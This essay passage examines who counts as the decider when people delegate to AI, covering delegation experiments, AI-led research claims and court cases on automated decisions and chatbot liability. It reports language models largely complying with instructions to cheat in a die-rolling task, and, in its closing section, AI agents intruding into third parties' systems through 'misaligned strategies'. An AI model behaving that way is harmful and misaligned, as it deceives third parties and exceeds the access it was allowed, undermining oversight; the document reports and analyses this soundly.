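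If the claim is true, the causal and tracking accounts diverge here. The user has become less of a cause of each step, yet the result follows her reasons more closely, because she doesn't want the tool to delete her files. But Anthropic sells the product and ran the tests itself, so independent tests would be more convincing. Nearly everyone also wants to stop a dangerous command, so the tests give no reason to expect the software to stop a step that is safe but isn't what this particular user wanted.

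Approval also makes it hard to say which of a person's reasons a decision should follow. In *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?*, Schrage imagines a finance chief who clears a queue of seventeen AI recommendations after midnight. Her approvals may conflict with priorities she set when she was rested.

Schrage suggests that the system should record conflicts between a user's standing rules and her later instructions. Suppose a user has told it to flag any contract renewal above 5%, and at eleven at night she tells it to push one through anyway. The system would log the conflict and raise it with her, without obeying or refusing. On Bratman's view, her standing rule has a claim to represent her own standpoint, so it may have more authority than the late instruction. But she may have learned something since she made the rule, such as that no other supplier can deliver in time. Schrage accepts that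 people should sometimes depart from their plans, and a record would at least let her judge in the morning whether this was such a case.

### When the AI acts alone

If the café's AI buys coffee without asking, the owner no longer contributes to each purchase, but she has started the system, given it a goal and kept the power to stop it. How much she has decided depends on how specific the goal is. "Buy 20 kilos from this firm every Monday" leaves the AI almost nothing to decide, while "Keep my costs down" lets it choose the supplier and perhaps decide whether to break a promise she made to the previous one.

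Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested how people behave when they can leave open how a task is done. In the first experiment, 597 people took part in a task that paid one cent for each point reported over ten die rolls, so anyone could earn more by reporting a higher number than the die had shown. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and the others had to delegate the reports to a program in one of three ways.

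| Who reports the rolls | What the participant specifies | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Each report | About 95% |
| A program that follows rules | What to report for each of the six possible results | About 75% |
| A program that learns from examples | Which of three sets of example reports it learns from | About 50% |
| A program that pursues a goal | A setting on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

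A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. Köbis and colleagues think a vague instruction makes cheating easier because people can profit from a lie without spelling it out.

The scoring may exaggerate the effect. The dial had seven settings, and only "maximize accuracy" counted as honest, so someone who turned it at random would count as honest about 14% of the time. But Köbis and colleagues also compared the size of the reported rolls, and their main findings held. The direction of the effect therefore seems reliable, even if the 15% figure is a poor measure of how many people set out to cheat.

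Suppose a participant chose "maximize profit", and the program reported a six when the die showed a two. Reporting sixes is the only way to maximize profit in this game, so she decided to cheat just as much as someone who wrote the rule "always report six", even though she didn't put the lie into words. She caused the false report, and the program would have reported honestly if she had turned the dial the other way.

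In business, the means are often less obvious. Köbis and colleagues mention ride-sharing algorithms set to maximise profit that prompted drivers to relocate to push up fares artificially. A manager who asked only for profit may never have thought of this method. She decided to pursue profit, but she did not decide to manipulate fares unless she found out what the system was doing and let it continue.

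In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for human and machine agents. About 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, by the writers' own description, close to the rate for explicit rules. There was no clear sign that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. This counts slightly against the explanation about vagueness, because ordinary language also lets people be vague. Perhaps the dial encouraged cheating by presenting profit as one of the goals people could choose.

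The agents' behavior differed more than the instructions they received. About half of the human agents refused to cheat fully when asked, although complying would have earned them more. The language models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, overwhelmingly complied. Explicit prohibitions written for the task reduced compliance but usually didn't eliminate it, and newer models may behave differently. A person who agrees to lie for someone else has made a decision of her own, since she could be expected to refuse. A program that almost always complies is closer to an instrument, so the person who instructed it is more clearly the decider.

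Delegation does not always make behaviour worse. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports an experiment in which participants could secretly let a language model make decisions that affected other people. They did so at an average rate of 41%, but payoffs were about the same as when everyone knew they were dealing with a person.

### What it means for an AI to lead research

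Companies that build AI systems also use them for research, and have published their own views of how people and AI divide the work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind these figures. In *Research acceleration*, published the same month, OpenAI said it had a system that could do well-defined research tasks under human direction, and that "people still set our research priorities".

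On a causal account, Claude led a piece of work if its own reasoning settled the open questions, such as which experiment to run next or when to abandon an approach. This would require Claude to have something like beliefs and goals that affect what it does, which is disputed. Leading 26% of the work also does not necessarily mean making 26% of the important decisions, since a researcher who spends an afternoon choosing a project may decide more than an AI system that spends weeks carrying it out.

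A tracking account attributes work to whoever's priorities it follows. If Anthropic's researchers lost interest in a problem and Claude's work changed to match, the work would follow their reasons no matter how much of it Claude did. OpenAI's statement about priorities is a tracking claim. The two companies' statements could therefore both be true of the same project, just as a head of department can choose a topic and leave a colleague to lead the research.

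People usually set research priorities in response to earlier results. If AI systems run the experiments and write the summaries, the people in charge still set the priorities, but a different summary might have led them to set different ones. Officials who read consultation responses that an AI has sorted are in the same position.

Human supervision could also be a formality, like the signature of a loan officer who signs everything. It would help to know how often supervisors changed Claude's plans and whether they caught mistakes planted on purpose.

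Relying on ratings by Anthropic's own models is a further weakness. If the models work from written records, they will miss choices that researchers made in conversation and may give too much credit to whoever wrote the plan down. Anthropic could check for these errors by asking researchers to rate a random sample of projects without seeing the models' ratings. It could also replace some of Claude's proposals with equally plausible ones and see whether the researchers noticed or the project simply took a different course.

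### Extending a person's agency or replacing it

There is a good case that handing decisions to AI can give people more control over what they care about. benjosaur imagines asking an AI agent to remember the birthday of a friend, Ann. Two weeks later it tells him to wish her well, and he does. Ann is delighted until he says his AI agent told him to. Yet nobody minds when a friend uses a calendar, which does much the same job. In both cases, the person had already decided they wanted to remember, and the tool made up for their poor memory.

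Sharma and colleagues hold that losing a skill is disempowering only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to her or act on that judgement. Someone who relies on satellite navigation may forget how to navigate by the stars, but she is no less able to go where she wants.

Delegation can also let people do things they could not do before. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, partly to find out whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work. It says it doesn't have a full answer yet. If such people can, the café owner could have an ordering program made to her wishes, when previously she had to accept whatever a software company sold, and more of what happens in her café would follow her reasons.

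Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, work out when it is rational to delegate. In one of their examples, recast here in terms of roads, a woman has to choose between two roads and thinks each is equally likely to be the open one. The open road is worth 1 to her and the closed one −1, so choosing for herself has an expected value of 0. She knows that the AI will be 80% confident of the right answer if the first road is open and 90% confident of it if the second is. The AI will therefore always pick the open road, so delegating has an expected value of 1.

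It takes much more to justify delegating *every* decision. Even if the AI shares her values, she has to trust its estimates completely. Herrmann and colleagues express this as

E(X | the AI expects X to be at least t) ≥ t,

for every quantity X and every threshold t. In words, whenever she learns that the AI expects something to be worth at least a certain amount, she must come to expect at least that amount too. If the AI's values may differ from hers, they prove that delegating everything is rational only if the two are almost perfectly aligned.

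The café owner can delegate a limited range of decisions to an AI whose values differ quite a lot from hers, because it may know more than she does or have options she lacks. People hire financial advisers for the same reason, even though they would rather not pay the fees. She could let an AI buy her coffee even if it slightly favours large suppliers, without letting it decide whether to sell the café.

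Herrmann and colleagues give a good account of when to delegate, but they don't address whose decisions the resulting ones are. It can be rational to hand over a decision completely, as a patient does when she lets a surgeon decide what to do during an operation. So even if people do better with an AI system, that doesn't show that it has extended their agency. Their satisfaction doesn't show this either, because people can come to approve of choices they never made.

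Better evidence would come from varying the person's reasons, or the facts that matter to them. Suppose a group of café owners write down what they care about before they start using an ordering agent. The experimenters then add a report to the market information that the cheapest supplier underpays its farmers, which should matter to some owners and not to others. If the agent stops buying from that supplier for the owners who care about farmers, or if those owners notice and step in, the agent has extended their agency. If it keeps buying from that supplier for them and they later explain why the orders were good, it has replaced their judgement.

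An owner's reasons can also change after she sets up the agent, so a single test at the start isn't enough. Experimenters could give the agent to randomly chosen owners and, a year later, ask all the owners, including those who never had it, to plan a month's orders without it. Those who had used the agent might be slower at comparing prices, which would matter little if they could keep it. It would matter more if they could no longer say what kind of coffee they wanted to sell.

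## How law settles who made a decision

If the café owner's ordering program agrees to buy more coffee than she can pay for, the supplier can probably hold her to the contract without first finding out whether the program extended her agency or replaced it. Courts ask who made a decision mainly when a legal rule depends on the answer. One rule may protect people against automated decisions, and another may stop an official from deciding the same matter twice. Because these rules have different purposes, courts have used different tests, and what counts as a decision under one test may not count under another.

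### A credit score that counted as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a poor score to a person called OQ in the court papers, and a lender then refused OQ a loan. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but treated the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

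The dispute was about Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Verfassungsblog (2023) divides the article into three conditions: there must be a decision about an individual, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects or significantly affect the person. Nobody doubted that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that being refused credit significantly affects a person, so the difficulty was whether a score is a decision.

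In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in making, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the finding that mattered most, that a poor score leads a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, applicants would have to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender usually doesn't know how the credit agency calculated the score.

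This is a causal test, because it depends on how strongly the score influences what the lender does, not on whose reasons the score follows. The finding about "almost all cases" is weaker evidence of influence than it looks because, like a loan officer's low override rate, it doesn't show whether banks follow the score or would have refused the same people anyway. According to Verfassungsblog, the Court of Justice relied on the German court's description of how lenders use the scores, so it did not have to distinguish between these possibilities itself.

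The finding also covers only poor scores, so it does not show that a good score settles an approval. A lender might refuse nearly everyone with a poor score and still turn down many people with good scores because they earn too little.

The judgment extended Article 22 to companies that supply a score for somebody else to use, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out. The bank can therefore still call the refusal its own decision, while the agency must meet the duties that come with making one.

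In a second judgment, in February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on what such an agency has to explain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied. It suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. Tracking accounts use this kind of counterfactual explanation, but it shows what the score responds to, not whether anyone at the agency wanted that.

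### A letter that was not a decision

An Australian taxpayer, Mr Pintarich, owed about $1.16 million, including roughly $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. Mr Celantano, the official who handled the request, discussed a lump-sum payment with Pintarich and then typed some details into a template. A computer generated a letter and the office sent it, but Celantano never read it.

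According to the letter, the office agreed to accept a "payout figure" of $839,115.43, including interest, by 30 January 2015. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. In May 2016 the office cancelled only a small part of the interest and wanted the rest. Pintarich replied that the office had already decided the matter in December 2014 and had no power to decide it again.

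In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three appeal judges of the Federal Court of Australia read the letter as Pintarich did, but he lost by two to one. The majority held that a decision to cancel interest requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. The letter was an outward act, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He had meant to let Pintarich pay the tax while the office kept considering the request. He also wrongly believed that he needed a senior officer's approval to cancel more than $75,000.

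AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) notes that the majority took its two-part test from an earlier case about a refugee tribunal. In that case a tribunal member had clearly made up his mind, and the court had to work out when his decision became final. Justice Kerr, who dissented, thought it a mistake to turn a remark made for that purpose into a general definition.

Kerr proposed asking whether the official was following the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would take the result for a decision. Celantano had the authority to cancel the interest, had the request in front of him, and meant to send a letter about it. Kerr compared him to someone who dictates a letter, gets back a faulty version and signs it without checking. A judge's order is still a decision when it fails to express what the judge intended, although there may be ways to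 correct it. If officials could disown letters by describing what had been in their minds, nobody could rely on a letter from the government.

Causal and tracking accounts both support the majority on the narrow point that Celantano did not decide to cancel the interest. His deliberation helped cause the letter, but it had led him to a different conclusion. The letter also did not follow his reasons, since he didn't want the sentence about interest in it. Kerr's argument is better understood as a reason for courts not to use a philosopher's notion of deciding here, because Pintarich and his bank could read the letter but had no access to Celantano's thoughts.

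The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought such a mix-up was unlikely to happen often. Kerr doubted this, because officials now rely so much on automated systems. He also wrote that the law's idea of a decision "cannot be static", because computers already make decisions in bulk without any human thinking about each one.

The facts did not raise that broader concern, because the computer filled in a template and did not assess whether Pintarich deserved relief. The court therefore did not have to say whether there would have been a decision if a program had assessed his request and granted it. Under a literal reading of the two-part test, there would not have been. But the majority said the test might not suit every issue, which leaves a later court some room to rule differently.

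Australian legislation can avoid the problem by treating a computer's output as an official's or agency's decision. Kerr cited a law on business names that already does this. A royal commission recommended a more general reform in 2023, after investigating Robodebt, an unlawful scheme that used averaged income figures to demand money from people on welfare. It called for a consistent legal framework for automated decisions by government, and the Attorney-General's Department began consulting on one in November 2024.

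A separate privacy law, passed in 2024, requires organisations from 10 December 2026 to disclose in their privacy policies when a program uses personal information to make decisions that could significantly affect people. The duty also covers programs that do something "substantially and directly related" to making such decisions, so a bank could not avoid it just because an officer signs the decision. The law doesn't change what counts as a decision in a case like Pintarich's.

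### What makes human involvement meaningful

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company cannot avoid the article by having an employee click "approve" on every result. The employee's oversight must be more than a token gesture. She needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and she should consider all the relevant data.

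Uber closed the accounts of drivers whom its software had flagged for suspected fraud, and said that its employees had reviewed the cases. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that the employees' involvement was much more than symbolic, so it treated the decisions as automated.

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it. Under the new rules, in force since February 2026, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Parliament did not define "meaningful" further, but ministers can make regulations about which kinds of involvement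 count.

The Act also loosened the rules that apply when a decision counts as automated. Companies used to need one of a few permitted grounds for an automated decision with significant effects. They can now make most such decisions if they tell the person about it and allow her to comment, contest the result and have a human intervene. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.

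The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025. It would clarify that a company can automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The proposal keeps the word "solely", so the question about human involvement would stay the same.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most systems for scoring people's creditworthiness. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the tendency to rely on it too much, and override it. These duties don't apply to credit scoring yet, because a 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027.

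For the bank, the current EU and UK rules on human involvement would probably give the following results.

| How the bank decides on a loan | Is there meaningful human involvement? |
|---|---|
| The officer reads the file and can refuse | Yes |
| The officer signs whatever the model recommends | No, since her signature is a token gesture |
| The officer reads every file and ends up agreeing with the model each time | Yes, but the bank may struggle to prove it |
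| An agent decides, and the officer looks at the file only if a customer complains | No, since she takes no part until after the decision |

So the rules require the officer to have authority and competence, not just to be present or to be a cause of the loan. This requirement is closest to Fischer and Ravizza's account, since it concerns whether the officer could respond to a good reason to refuse. Britain's data protection regulator goes a little further in its guidance on AI, advising that reviewers should have actual influence on the decision and consider additional factors.

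But no one has to show that the officer's decisions would change with her reasons, as a full tracking test would require. A bank can give her authority in a job description and make her competent through training, but only a record of how she handles good and bad recommendations would show whether she uses that authority and competence. The rules don't oblige the bank to test her with bad ones, so a regulator who suspects that the review is a formality will have to infer it from things like the size of her queue. Even a reviewer who uses her judgement may be following the bank's targets rather than her own view of the applicant, and the rules don't specify whose reasons should count.

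The same problem arises in employment. In September 2026 California banned employers from leaving a decision to fire someone to an AI system alone, a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill containing a similar ban. If "alone" means only that no human took part, an employer could comply by having a manager sign each dismissal. If courts interpret it as the Amsterdam court interpreted "solely", the manager will have to do more than sign. The second reading makes much more sense of the ban, because hardly anyone who objects to being fired by software would be satisfied if a manager approved the dismissal without reading the file.

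### A chain of people who can each deny deciding

These questions become hard when several people stand between a machine's output and its effect, as in an American lawsuit over a program called nH Predict. The program compares a patient with earlier patients to estimate how long she will need care after leaving hospital. naviHealth, which the insurer UnitedHealth bought in 2020, used it for members of Medicare Advantage plans, private plans within the US public health insurance scheme for older people.

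In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, the estates of former patients and other members allege that the company used the program in place of doctors' judgement to cut off payment for care. According to the complaint, employees had to keep patients' stays close to the program's predictions or risk discipline. It also alleges an error rate above 90%, on the ground that patients who appealed against a refusal nearly always won.

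UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It describes the program as a guide to what care a patient may need, and says medical directors decide coverage under Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

Even if the allegations are true, each participant could offer a defence. The developers could say that they only predicted a length of stay. An employee who kept to the prediction could say that she was meeting a target and that a doctor made the final decision. The doctor could say that he relied on the file he was given, and the insurer could say that it left medical questions to doctors. All of these statements could be accurate. Everyone would have contributed to the refusal, but it might be that nobody considered whether *this* patient was well enough to go home.

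One could test this by changing the prediction on some files and seeing whether the doctors' decisions changed too. If they did, the prediction influenced them, and the Court of Justice's reasoning about SCHUFA would suggest treating it as at least part of the decision. The success rate on appeal can't replace such a test. Only about 0.2% of members appeal, according to the complaint, and those who do probably have stronger cases. A 90% success rate among them is a reason to investigate, but it isn't the error rate for all refusals.

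In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims, mainly because federal Medicare law displaces the state laws behind them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith proceed. UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and did not mention AI. To decide whether UnitedHealth broke that promise, a court may have to determine who made the decisions.

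At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide whether the program denied anybody care. By early 2026 the parties were still gathering evidence, and no court had found that nH Predict, or anyone who used it, made the disputed decisions.

### Answering for a chatbot

Courts can often avoid the question of who made a decision by asking who owed what to whom. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could claim the reduced fare after travelling. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

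The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. It found that the airline owed a duty of care to people who used the chatbot and had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

In a passage that Low (2024) quotes in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Air Canada denied liability for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, without explaining why. The tribunal inferred that the airline was "in effect" treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just a part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website. The decision is a little more complicated than the common retelling, in which an airline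 blamed its chatbot.

The tribunal therefore had to find that the statement was careless, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and that there was a loss. Air Canada was liable even though nobody there had decided to tell Moffatt something false. The tribunal did not need to ask whether the chatbot had beliefs or goals, or whether anyone at the airline had approved the answer.

The case's authority is limited. Hedley's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls the case a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. A post with the same title on Barry Sookman's blog (2024) describes it as a small step from earlier law, which dealt with companies' liability for automated tools they had programmed in advance. That seems right, though the step may be bigger for systems that act than for systems that only answer questions.

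The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) lists American rules that work in a similar way. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a leading summary of US agency law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not an agent. Nearly every state has also adopted a law under which a program can bind its user to a contract that no human reviewed. A program might meet all of List's conditions for free will and still count as a tool under these rules. Treating programs as tools works against companies, because a company can sometimes escape liability for an employee who was acting for his own purposes, but it can't use that defense for a tool.

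US courts have also used "agent" in another sense. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that a company selling AI hiring software could be liable for discrimination as the employer's agent. That argument does not require him to show that the software itself decided to reject him.

### Acts that nobody ordered

Moffatt asked the chatbot the kind of question it was there to answer. Liability is harder to establish when an AI agent does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted. In 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents interfered with other organisations' systems and, according to Dickinson Wright, says it has notified dozens of third parties. The most serious case it admits to is the compromise of systems at the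 AI company Hugging Face, which it attributes to models that resorted to "misaligned strategies" on hard tasks.

A company can acknowledge an incident without accepting legal liability for it. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI under a California law against unauthorised computer access. OpenAI is contesting the suit and points to its published technical report, its decision to slow development and a model it held back. Florida's attorney general has also sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

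If nobody at a company wanted its agents to break into anything, the intrusions did not follow the company's reasons, and no one there decided on the targets. The company is still a cause of them because it decided to run the agents. American hacking laws don't easily fit this combination, which leaves a legal counterpart of the responsibility gap. As Dickinson Wright explains, these laws generally require someone to have acted intentionally or knowingly, and that is hard to show of a company that had no idea what its agents were doing.

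On 1 October 2026 two US senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act to deal with this. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes three main provisions:

- Operators would come under the federal hacking statute if they knowingly ran an AI agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking.
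- Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent was capable of hacking and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.
- The federal attorney general and the states' attorneys general could sue to stop operators and developers from committing such offences.

The bill would hold companies and people liable, not the agents themselves, despite the headline. Developers would be liable based on what they knew about the agent and what they failed to do, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone chose the target. The provision on operators is less clear. In MeriTalk's wording, the agent "recklessly causes" the damage, and a court could hardly apply that without deciding what makes a program reckless. Hawley's own account, quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, avoids this problem by making users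 liable when *they* deploy agents recklessly.

Hawley thinks of agents as products, and says that whoever makes a product recklessly should answer for the harm it does. He and Senator Dick Durbin have introduced another bill, the AI LEAD Act, which would apply this idea more widely. According to his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, it would classify AI systems as products, so that people could bring product liability claims against companies whose systems harmed them. When a toaster catches fire, people don't ask whether the toaster or its manufacturer decided to start the fire. An AI agent is less like a toaster, as people in the bank-hacking experiments evidently felt when they named the AI as the main cause, but a court could award damages without settling whether the AI or the company made the decision.

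The AI Agent Accountability Act was still a bill when Dickinson Wright wrote about it on 9 November. Bills that have not passed lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027, so its sponsors may have to introduce it again. Its prospects are uncertain. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) sees support in both parties for some AI legislation, but expects divided government to limit what passes. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) likewise expects passage to be difficult, partly because President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry.

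Companies are also dividing up liability by contract. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers has changed its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term can settle which company pays, although it would not normally stop an injured outsider from suing the provider. It can't change which company made the decision. If the bank signed these terms and its lending agent then refused a thousand people because of a fault in the provider's model, the bank might have to pay for a decision that none of its employees made.
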